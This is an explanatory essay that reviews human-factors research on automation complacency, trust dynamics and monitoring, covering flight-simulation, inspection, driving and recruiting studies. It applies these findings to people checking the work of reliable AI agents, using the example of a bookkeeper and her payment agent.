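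Sensitivity matters most when a system gets slightly worse and nobody announces it. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. An automated aid marked the scratches, and training on at least 60 screens showed participants its reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants pressed a "Failure" button as soon as they judged the aid had got worse.

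The researchers fitted curves for how likely people were to have pressed the button after a given number of screens. The curves give these chances for a typical participant after all 100 screens.

| True loss of reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People were slow to notice losses in reliability. After 20 screens, there was only about a 14% chance that they had reported even a 10-point loss. By the end, the loss needed for a 50% chance of a report was 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% reliability and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance.

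Participants were readier to report a decline in the less reliable aid, whether or not they had reason to, so their lower threshold for it doesn't show that they judged it better. Even when that aid had not got worse, a typical participant had nearly a one-in-three chance of reporting a decline. With the 90% aid, participants missed more of the small declines but raised far fewer false alarms.

A decline in reliability is hard to notice partly because the extra errors can look like chance variation. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in 100 screens on average, but the number often varies by three either way. A fall to 85% adds only five errors on average. If an agent's success rate falls from 99% to 98%, its failure rate doubles, but the user can expect just one extra failure in 100 tasks, and about 13% of users would still see no failures at all. The inspectors at least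 knew to look for a decline, whereas few people who use an agent for their daily work count its failures.

### Losing trust and regaining it

Trust can react to a failure differently from beliefs about reliability. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design of the classic experiment, which Lee and Moray reported in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant over three days and could set two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust grew slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

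Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on the same simulated plant, reports that a fault affected trust over several trials, so recovery took time. But Lee and Moray's statistical model of trust includes only one previous trial, and Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, note that adding earlier trials did not improve its fit. The two findings are compatible because each trust rating depends on the one before it, as in the delta rule, so a fault keeps affecting trust after the operator has stopped thinking about it.

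Yang and colleagues measured more closely how trust rises and falls. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After each final answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took about three pieces of correct advice to make up for one wrong one.

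The delta rule produces this asymmetry without any bias towards bad news, although researchers often describe the asymmetry as such a bias. A failure lowers an estimate *r* by *αr*, while a success raises it by *α*(1 − *r*). At an estimate of 75%, a failure moves it three times as far as a success, and at 99% it moves it 99 times as far. The match with the trust ratings suggests that people update their trust this way, but doesn't prove it. If they did, changes in trust should have differed between the 70% and 90% aids, but the study found no significant difference.

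Bad advice also reduced trust more when it led people to abandon a correct answer (5.0 points) than when they kept their answer (3.7 points). An agent may therefore keep more trust if a careful user keeps catching its mistakes than if the same mistakes go unchecked, even though it is equally reliable in both cases.

Trust is especially hard to build in a system that starts badly. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge whether a briefly shown pattern was more blue or more orange, with advice from an aid. For one group, the aid improved over 300 trials from 50% reliability, the level of chance, to 100%, but their trust declined. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust increased. Participants never learned whether the aid had been right, and the colours were so evenly mixed that they could hardly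 tell for themselves, which may be why some didn't notice that the aid had become perfect.

In the studies of ships, pictures and coloured patterns, people kept seeing the aid's advice whether or not they trusted it. A user who takes a job away from an agent loses that evidence. The bookkeeper who pays every supplier by hand after the credit note no longer sees the agent succeed, so under any of these learning models her estimate of its reliability stays where it was after the failure, even if the agent improves a good deal.

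### From one answer to other tasks

All of these experiments repeat one kind of task, but people use an agent for many kinds and have to guess how well it will do on a new one. To study how they guess, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, showed people a question and whether a language model or a person had answered it correctly, then asked how likely that model or person was to answer another question correctly. They collected nearly 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task.

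People's guesses followed consistent patterns that the researchers could partly predict, and they worked considerably better for human performance than for language models. If a person can solve a hard problem in algebra, an easier one is usually safe. As Fithian's analysis of software tasks suggests, that inference is less reliable for AI. Participants also changed their opinion of a model more after a wrong answer than after a right one. (Errors on tasks that people find easy may be particularly damaging.)

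In the study, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have chosen to give them when mistakes had serious consequences. The models' good answers had encouraged people to use them for questions they couldn't answer correctly. Models have improved greatly since then and would make fewer errors on the same questions today. But a bookkeeper who has watched an agent sort out a difficult foreign-currency account will still expect it to handle a credit note, because an accountant who could do the first could also do the second.

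## Why people check reliable systems less

A bookkeeper who expects an agent to handle the next invoice correctly still has to decide whether to check it. Checking takes time, so it pays only if it prevents more loss on average than it costs:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is how likely the user thinks a failure is, *d* is the chance that a check catches a failure, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of one check. Suppose a wrong payment costs the firm £100, a check takes £2 of the bookkeeper's time, and she catches 80% of the errors in the invoices she checks. Checking then pays if she believes more than 2.5% of the payments are wrong, since 2 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.025.

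Each check costs £2 and saves an average of £4 if the agent fails 5% of the time, but only 80p if it fails 1% of the time. If all invoices look alike to her, then under the rule she should check every one when her estimate of the failure rate is above 2.5% and none when it is below, so a small drop in her estimate can end her checking altogether. If someone correctly believes that an agent fails 5% of the time and learns by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, their estimate will fall below the threshold after seven successes in a row. The agent has a 70% chance of succeeding seven times running.

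The threshold also depends on the stakes, and falls to 0.025% if a wrong payment would cost £10,000. A user who can sort payments by size should therefore keep checking the large ones long after the small ones stop being worth checking.

### When checking less is reasonable

By this reasoning, people are often right to check a reliable system less. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made this objection to complacency research in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the term's use in accident investigations, quotes their complaint that the term blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

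They argued that a missed failure does not prove that anyone monitored too little. For example, suppose a person has several instruments to watch and can look at each one only every 20 seconds. If a fault is visible for 10 seconds, that person will miss half of the faults, however diligent they are. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often people look with how often they ought to look.

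Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted such a comparison in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated which division of attention would incur the smallest penalty in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People who had highly reliable automation with a constant failure rate did monitor it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model's best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, but under the threshold above, a more reliable system needs less checking. Whether someone counts as complacent therefore depends partly on the penalties the researcher assumes.

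Rarely checking a system is more clearly a mistake if people do worse with the system than without it, or if they keep neglecting to check it when they know how often it fails and would bear the loss themselves. It is also a mistake if it rests on a wrong estimate of the risk. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance describes, separates people who don't perceive a risk from those who perceive and accept it. A bookkeeper who doesn't perceive the risk needs better information about the agent. If she accepts the risk, she may be acting sensibly, or she may be saving her own time at her employer's expense.

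### The flight simulation

Much of the evidence on complacency comes from experiments that use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program. NASA developed it to imitate the work of a flight crew without requiring participants to know how to fly. The screen shows several tasks at once. In one window, participants use a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target. In another, they switch pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. A third window shows engine gauges, where a pointer sometimes moves out of its normal range.

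An automated system normally corrects these engine malfunctions. When it fails to correct one, the participant has a few seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. Researchers record how many failures people catch, how long they take to respond and how many false alarms they raise. They also measure performance on the joystick and fuel tasks to see whether people neglected the gauges to keep up with those tasks.

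In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used this set-up to produce what they described as the first evidence of how complacency affects performance. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability. The participants could evidently see the failures, and missed them because they were doing other things.

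A comparison with manual monitoring answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a review of earlier research, Merritt and colleagues (2019) report that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored the gauges without automation. Both groups had the same gauges and the same other work, so display design can't explain the difference. Checking less may still have been sensible, since people with automation had less reason to look.

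### A single failure

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than real cockpit equipment does. In the more reliable version of the 1993 study, it missed two of 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, mentions operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours of use.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to such conditions by letting the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. When participants also had to do the joystick and fuel tasks, about half missed the failure. They were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

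Showing each participant a single failure makes the experiment more realistic, but less precise because each person provides only one result. If 10 people in a group of 20 miss the failure, for example, the true proportion could be from about 27% to 73%. Replications therefore matter more here than in experiments where each person sees dozens of failures.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring its displays. They also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Like Molloy and Parasuraman, they found that people monitored highly reliable automation poorly. Bailey's (2004) dissertation on this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that monitoring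 of very reliable systems kept getting worse as participants gained experience. Displays that took more thought to interpret made both problems worse.

That last result is discouraging for people who supervise AI agents, because checking an agent's work is harder than reading a gauge. A person can see at a glance whether a gauge's pointer is in range, but checking a payment requires comparing an invoice with an order, and checking a code change requires understanding the code.

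### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Experience in the job offers only limited protection against complacency. Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have observed it in experts as well as novices, although experts may still catch more failures overall.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Ice calls for different responses depending on whether it forms on the wings or the tail. Pilots had one of two aids: one reported where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped a great deal when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended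 an action.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found a similar loss among air traffic controllers using an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice it than when they had worked without the aid. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often. Unlike a count of missed failures, eye-tracking can distinguish people who did not look from people who looked and still missed the problem.

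### Trust ratings and monitoring

If people monitored poorly mainly because they trusted a system too much, researchers could identify those at risk by asking how much they trust it. Bailey's results give some support to this idea. Trust rose with the system's reliability, and people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well.

Trust in automation and dependence on it tend to rise together, but the correlation is often low, according to a presentation from the US National Academies. The presentation warns against using trust ratings as a substitute for observing behaviour. A correlation of 0.3, for instance, would show up clearly in a large study but would account for only 9% of the variation in monitoring between people.

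The checking threshold helps explain why people check reliable systems less, since a busy user has to put off more work to check an agent than an idle user does, even if they trust it equally.

### Is the first failure the worst?

Several researchers have suggested that people cope worst with the first failure after a long run of successes, an idea known as the first-failure effect. People have not seen the system fail before then, whereas by the next failure they know that it can happen and roughly what it looks like.

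In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested how people respond when an automated aid first fails. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave either no advice or wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

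Participants who suddenly had no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. For an AI agent, the closest equivalents are stopping in the middle of a job and making a wrong payment.

The experiment shows that a first failure is harmful, but not that it is more harmful than the second or third. Studies comparing first and later failures have had mixed results, and a fair comparison is difficult. Each person can have only one first failure, and by the time later ones occur, they have had more practice with the task and may be more tired. A first failure may also look worse than the others only because it happened to be harder to spot.

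First failures are worth taking seriously however this dispute is resolved. If an agent fails once in 200 jobs, the first failure may be the only one its user sees for months.

### How reliable a system has to be

Two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many earlier studies, examine when imperfect automation helps. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies of systems that indicate whether something is wrong, such as alarms. The benefit of these systems disappeared when reliability fell to about 70%, and below that level people did worse with the automation than without it. Reliability also made more difference when people had a heavy workload, presumably because they depended more on the automation so they could attend to other tasks.

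*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but that many still depend on it below a reliability of about 75%, when they would do better without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the threshold at 70–75% and suggests that people keep using flawed aids to save mental effort for their other work. Relying on such an aid looks more like a real mistake than rarely checking a 99% reliable system, unless the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost.

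The 70% figure is an average over particular tasks, so it should not be treated as a minimum standard for AI agents. An aid that is right 80% of the time is of little use to someone who is right 95% of the time without it. The studies also measured advice about whether a problem existed, and a false alarm is usually easier to undo than a wrong payment.

In the other meta-analysis, from 2014, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues studied how much of the work the automation does. Automation can collect information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. The team ranked the systems within each of 18 experiments by how much of this work each one did, then calculated how consistently the results followed that ranking. A score of 1 means that the results always improved with more automation, and −1 means that they always got worse.

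| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 |

More automation helped in routine operation but did harm when the automation failed. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to felling a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The harm seemed most likely when a system chose actions rather than only interpreting information. An AI agent that does a whole job goes well past that point, since it also carries out the actions it chooses.

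The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. Both negative correlations only just reached statistical significance, in tests for an effect in one direction, and some experiments found no loss. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as fundamentally different from simple laboratory systems.

The second row of the table shows how well people resumed the work by hand after a complete breakdown, but an agent's user more often needs to notice that a finished result is wrong. These two abilities don't always decline together. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended repairs, and a third made the repairs once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. Only the third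 made students worse at taking over by hand, but students were about as likely to accept diagnoses without enough checking whichever aid they had.

### Attention on other work

People may fail to act on an error because they are not looking, because they look but do not see it, or because they see it but expect the system to deal with it. Reminders to look are likely to help only in the first case, so it helps to know how common each case is.

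The life-support simulation lets researchers measure how much people check before accepting a diagnosis. Gauge readings and graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for 10 seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm most faults, so researchers can compare the readings a participant opened with the ones needed.

Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies, published by Bahner and others in 2008, that used this simulation. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Among participants who had, only a minority accepted the wrong diagnosis. In this simulation, incomplete checking therefore caused more of the errors than poor judgment did.

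Attention can also drift when no other task competes for it. The 2017 review on mind wandering points out that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and suggests that their thoughts drift more readily when a system seems not to need them. The evidence from partly automated cars is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, while others did not.

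### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more errors when errors are rare, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, a task similar to screening baggage with X-rays. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

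In a 2007 follow-up, the same group found that the volunteers had become readier to decide that a picture contained nothing, although their ability to see the tools had not declined. This habit reduces false alarms and saves time, and someone who almost always finds nothing has good reason to stop searching early.

Some of the misses are hasty responses. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer in a simpler search task, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people often missed rare targets in images resembling X-rayed bags even when they could correct themselves.

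If the same thing happens with invoices, rarer errors make checking less valuable because fewer payments are wrong and a check is less likely to catch the ones that are. Suppose a missed error loses £100 and a check costs £2. A bookkeeper who catches 93% of errors should check if she expects more than 2.2% of payments to be wrong. If she catches only 70%, the threshold rises to 2.9%. None of this research studied invoices, and comparing two numbers is unlike searching a picture, so the figures from Wolfe and colleagues may not carry over.

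### Watching a failure happen

The clearest evidence that looking may not be enough comes from a test-track study in Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car whose automation steered and braked almost perfectly. At the end of the drive, the car did not react to an obstacle ahead, which was either a stationary car or a large bag.

The researchers had explained the system's limits to the drivers and told them they were responsible for supervising it. In some conditions, reminders also kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. They had apparently expected the car to deal with it and realised too late that it would not.

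Manzey and colleagues found signs of something similar in the second of their two experiments. Some participants opened the readings that contradicted the aid's diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The researchers suggest that people may notice a contradiction but give more weight to the aid, or may look at the reading without taking it in.

A user watching an AI agent could easily make the same mistake. If the agent deletes a folder the user knows is important, the user may assume that it has made a copy or has a reason that will soon become clear. Capable agents often do have such a reason, so the assumption is hard to unlearn.

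### Better AI and less careful recruiters

Most of these experiments compare automation with no automation, or reliable automation with much less reliable automation. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, examines whether a better AI system always leads to better decisions, a question closer to the choice an employer faces. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some recruiters received recommendations from a higher-quality AI and others from a lower-quality one.

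Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each application, were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and improved as they learned to work with it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

This saving of effort is hard to defend as rational, at least from the employer's point of view, because the final decisions were worse. But the result does not show that better AI generally does harm. The recruiters knew enough to correct a poor recommendation, and the lower-quality AI gave them many to correct. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a user's extra care can prevent errors in at most 1% of jobs, which leaves little room to make up for a less reliable agent.

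### What keeps people checking

Practice alone does not seem to improve monitoring. Bailey's participants became worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience, which makes sense if people conclude from each uneventful session that they do not need to check.

Training works better when it includes failures. In one of the 2008 studies, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on the life-support simulation. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could. The first group later checked more of the readings, though still not all that they needed. The study was small, and it tested people soon after training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. Under the delta rule, the benefit should fade as people see more successes.

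Another option is to hand the work back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, temporarily gave participants in a flight simulation manual control of the automated task, either at a set point or when a participant's monitoring had been poor. Both methods improved monitoring once the automation resumed. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated neural network that reproduces both the basic complacency effect and this recovery, so the benefit may not require a deliberate change of strategy. The bookkeeper could similarly process one batch a month by hand, which would keep up her skills but take some of the time that the agent saves her.

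Airports use a method that takes less time. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. These tests make targets less rare, give immediate feedback and record how many the screener catches. Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 study supports the principle. After short periods with many targets and full feedback, volunteers remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. People who report targets more readily also raise more false alarms, which take time to resolve.

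A firm could plant wrong payments among an agent's invoices in the same way, if its software removed them before any money moved. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones. If they were all misplaced decimal points, staff would get good at spotting those but might still pay a credit note. Staff would also need a reason to find the planted errors, because missing one costs the firm nothing.

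A more drastic proposal is to make the system itself less reliable. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) tested this in several settings, including two studies of recommendation systems with more than 500 participants each. Explanations and user controls, which designers often add to increase trust, could lead people to trust the system too much. Lower-quality recommendations reduced this excess trust by encouraging people to use their own judgment.

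A few poor film recommendations may be worth accepting if they help people judge recommendations better, but the same trade looks bad for the bookkeeper. If her agent's failure rate rose from 1% to 5% and she responded by checking every payment, she would catch 80% of the errors. That would leave 1% of payments wrong, the same as before, and she would have spent £2 on each check.

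## Steady, fluctuating and clustered failures

Making an agent less reliable can keep its user alert, but it causes more failures. The 1993 flight simulation showed that the timing of failures also affects how well people monitor automation.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on the simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The automation's reliability stayed at one level, either high or low, for some of them and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others. People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it alternated.

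The automation corrected 87.5% of engine malfunctions at the high reliability level and 56.25% at the low one. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, so it failed to correct two of them at the high level and seven at the low one.

| Schedule | Failures per ten minutes | Failures in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, high reliability | 2 | 24 |
| Steady, low reliability | 7 | 84 |
| Alternating | 2 or 7 | 54 |

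The alternating automation was 71.9% reliable on average, which matches the average for the two steady groups pooled together but not for either group alone. Pooling them made sense in 1993 because the two groups did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught.

That similarity is surprising, because people whose automation failed to correct seven of 16 malfunctions had good reason to watch it. If they were as inattentive as people whose automation failed on only two of 16, their inattention probably came from the steadiness of the failure rate and not its level.

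### Fixed views and reminders

One proposed cause is premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of the system in the first few minutes, when they have no reason to question it. If the system keeps behaving the same way, they never re-examine that view. Alternating reliability would prevent this because the system's behavior soon changes.

The difference between steady and alternating automation appeared after about 20 minutes, when everyone with alternating automation had been through one period of high reliability and one of low reliability. This timing fits the idea of early commitment, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a low-reliability period reminds people the automation can fail and gives them practice in spotting failures. In the ship experiments, people's estimates also lagged behind changes in reliability, so some of the caution from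 a low-reliability period should last into the next high-reliability one.

These explanations predict different results for the group with steady, low reliability. If people commit early to a fixed view, this group should miss many failures. If reminders matter more, it should catch most of them, because it gets seven reminders every ten minutes. The 1993 result favours early commitment, but it needs to be replicated in other experiments.

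### The replications

Singh et al. (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether people had missed failures because the gauges were at the edge. Six people used automation that was always 87.5% reliable, and six used automation whose reliability alternated. Monitoring was again poor only in the steady group, so the position of the gauges was not the cause. But the study had no group with steady, low reliability. The alternating group encountered more than twice as many failures, and this alone could explain why they monitored better.

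Bagheri and Jamieson ran a closer replication with all of the original schedules in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Of the 24 participants, six were assigned to each steady reliability level and six to each order of alternation. People with steady, high reliability caught the fewest failures. They did worse than people with alternating automation even in ten-minute blocks when both groups had two failures, so the failure rate at the time can't explain the difference.

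Unlike in 1993, the group with steady, low reliability caught significantly more failures than the group with steady, high reliability, and about as many as the alternating groups. This supports the reminder explanation. In 11 of 12 blocks, the steady, low-reliability group did slightly worse than people whose alternating automation was equally unreliable. Steadiness may have had a small effect, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Bagheri and Jamieson suspect that some undocumented detail of the original procedure explains the difference from the 1993 results.

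Inattention may sustain itself. In the replication, if a participant did not respond to a failure within 10 seconds, the gauge reset itself and nobody told the participant about the miss. Someone who caught only 28 of the 84 failures and took the rest for successes would think the automation was about 85% reliable, when it was really 56%. A group that started out inattentive could therefore stay that way, while a more careful group would soon see how bad the automation was. With six people in a group, a few careful ones could change the result.

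Bagheri and Jamieson also tracked participants' eyes. Participants whose automation was steadily and highly reliable went longest between looks at the gauges, and longer gaps were associated with fewer detections (r = −0.57). Their gaps grew for the first half hour but then shrank towards those of the other groups, whereas growing complacency should have kept lengthening them. These participants also had the least confidence in their own monitoring, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They may have started checking the gauges more often because they suspected they were missing something.

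Ratings of trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is weak evidence that the schedules left trust unchanged. The test had a power of only 0.3, so it would miss a real difference about 70% of the time. People who trusted the automation more caught fewer failures (a correlation of −0.39) and looked at the gauges less often.

The experiments are good evidence that people monitor steady, highly reliable automation worse than automation that has regular bad spells. The evidence that steadiness itself causes the problem is much weaker, since it depends on a group that did badly in one experiment and well in another. Bad spells may not be necessary for better monitoring, because in the 1996 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, giving people temporary manual control also improved their monitoring afterwards.

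### Regular failures that nobody can foresee

People do worse with the more regular system because they can't tell from a constant failure rate which malfunction the automation will fail to correct. With no particular moment to watch for, they can either watch all the time or risk missing a failure, and many take the risk because they have two other tasks to do.

Alternating reliability did not make individual failures predictable either; at most, someone who worked out the schedule would know when failures were more common. Seven of every nine failures came in the bad spells, so a person who watched only then could catch up to 78% of them in half the time. But participants can't have done only that, because they also monitored better during good spells than the group with steady, high reliability did. Fluctuation seems to have made them more watchful in general.

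This extra watchfulness could outweigh a large difference in reliability. If people with steady, highly reliable automation caught a third of their 24 failures, they missed 16. People with alternating automation caught 82% of their 54 failures and missed about ten, even though their automation failed more than twice as often. But they also had to correct about 44 failures by hand, compared with eight for the other group, which would not be worthwhile if each correction took long.

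### When the errors come

The flight simulation varied both the number of failures and their timing. The main experiment in Sanchez's 2006 dissertation, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, later published as a journal article, kept the number fixed. Sixty younger and 60 older adults operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They used keys to keep a drifting square inside a box while a warning system was meant to alert them to deer. To check the system, they had to hold down another key to see the view ahead, and they could not control the square while doing so.

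The warning system made 11 errors in 240 periods of 15 seconds, so it was 95.4% reliable. For half of the participants, ten of the errors were false alarms. For the other half, ten were misses, in which a deer appeared without a warning. The remaining error was of the other type. The penalty for failing to deal with an error was the same for both types. The errors were either spread over the hour or concentrated in its first or second half.

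People who had the errors in the second half trusted the system least at the end and thought it least reliable. Recent errors may count for more, as they do under the delta rule, or errors may surprise people more after half an hour of perfect performance. Sanchez asked for ratings only at the end, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The lower estimates of reliability came from the older participants. Younger participants gave similar estimates regardless of when the errors came, although their trust ratings did differ.

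People who had errors throughout the hour also checked more overall than those whose errors all came in the first half, though the effect depended on the type of error.

Sanchez's fitted trend lines for the younger adults show how quickly checking declined without errors. In the two groups whose errors came late, 70% and 82% looked at the view during a typical silent period at the start. After half an hour of perfect performance, only 13% and 31% did. Both groups had seen the same performance by then, so the gap between them shows how much groups of ten can differ by chance. Once misses began in one of the groups, the share who looked during silent periods rose from about a quarter to two-thirds.

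A cluster of errors also had a lasting effect. Among younger adults who had misses only in the first half hour, about 45% were still looking during silent periods at the end, more than in either of the other groups that had gone half an hour without seeing an error. The groups are too small to estimate how much longer this caution would have lasted, but it was trending downward.

Several failures in a row may do less damage to trust than the same number spread out. Sanchez notes that in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant experiment, a failure after a reliable period lowered trust significantly, while a failure after other failures had little effect. During a long run of failures, trust even began to recover. The delta rule explains the shrinking losses, since each failure lowers an already low estimate by less, but it can't explain a rise while the system is still failing. Operators may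 have got used to the fault or learned to work around it.

### Learning which errors to expect

Participants in Sanchez's experiment also learned what kind of error the system made. People whose system gave mostly false alarms checked the view when the alarm sounded but relied more on the system when it was silent. People whose system mostly missed events did the reverse. Nobody had told them which errors to expect, only that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect".

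This is a modest example of a recognisable failure pattern. An alarm or a silence indicated whether an error of the usual type was possible, though not whether the system was wrong. Younger adults used this to save effort, although they took longer to stop checking alarms than silences. Most older adults kept checking alarms even when nearly all the errors were misses. A separate group of 20 younger adults with experience of farm vehicles also relied less on the alarms than those without such experience.

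Misses lowered trust more than false alarms did, but participants thought the system was equally reliable in both cases. The 95.4% figure partly obscures how often the system missed deer, because it includes every quiet period without a deer as a success. In the condition with mostly misses, the system overlooked one deer in six.

### Small faults that do no harm

If people need reminders that a system can fail, harmless faults might provide them. In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray studied operators of a simulated process plant and found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators who trusted the automation less also monitored it more.

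They were also more likely to reject it and do the work by hand, so a harmless fault can lead to disuse as well as better monitoring. Distrust spread between functions of the same component, but not to independent components. If a bookkeeper sees her agent misspell a supplier's name in a summary, she may check its payments more closely, which would be useful, or stop using it for payments.

According to Lee and See's review, Muir and Moray also found that a fault of varying size reduced trust more than a large constant one. This is compatible with the flight simulation, where steady failures led to worse monitoring, because "constant" describes the size of the fault in one study and the rate of failure in the other. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers too little by the same amount, but a constant failure rate doesn't allow that kind of correction. Lower trust can also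 accompany better monitoring.

In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with undergraduates and a simulated pasteurisation plant, but did not replicate a finding about how trust develops. In the original study, trust depended first on faith (a belief that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen), then on dependability and finally on predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The students also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators.

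The entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the outcome simply as "failed". The failure concerns the order in which trust develops, and it is not evidence against Muir and Moray's result on harmless faults.

### Much rarer failures

The flight automation failed to correct at least one in eight malfunctions, and Sanchez's warning system was wrong about once in 22 periods. Many agents fail less often than that on routine work. At 99% reliability, the flight automation would have failed about twice in the two hours.

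With so few failures, people could hardly notice any fluctuation. Suppose the automation averaged 99% reliability but failed three times as often in bad spells as in good ones. About 79% of the ten-minute bad spells would still contain no failures, so they would not remind users that the automation can fail. The decline in checking during error-free periods is more likely to carry over, because a 99% reliable agent has much longer error-free periods.

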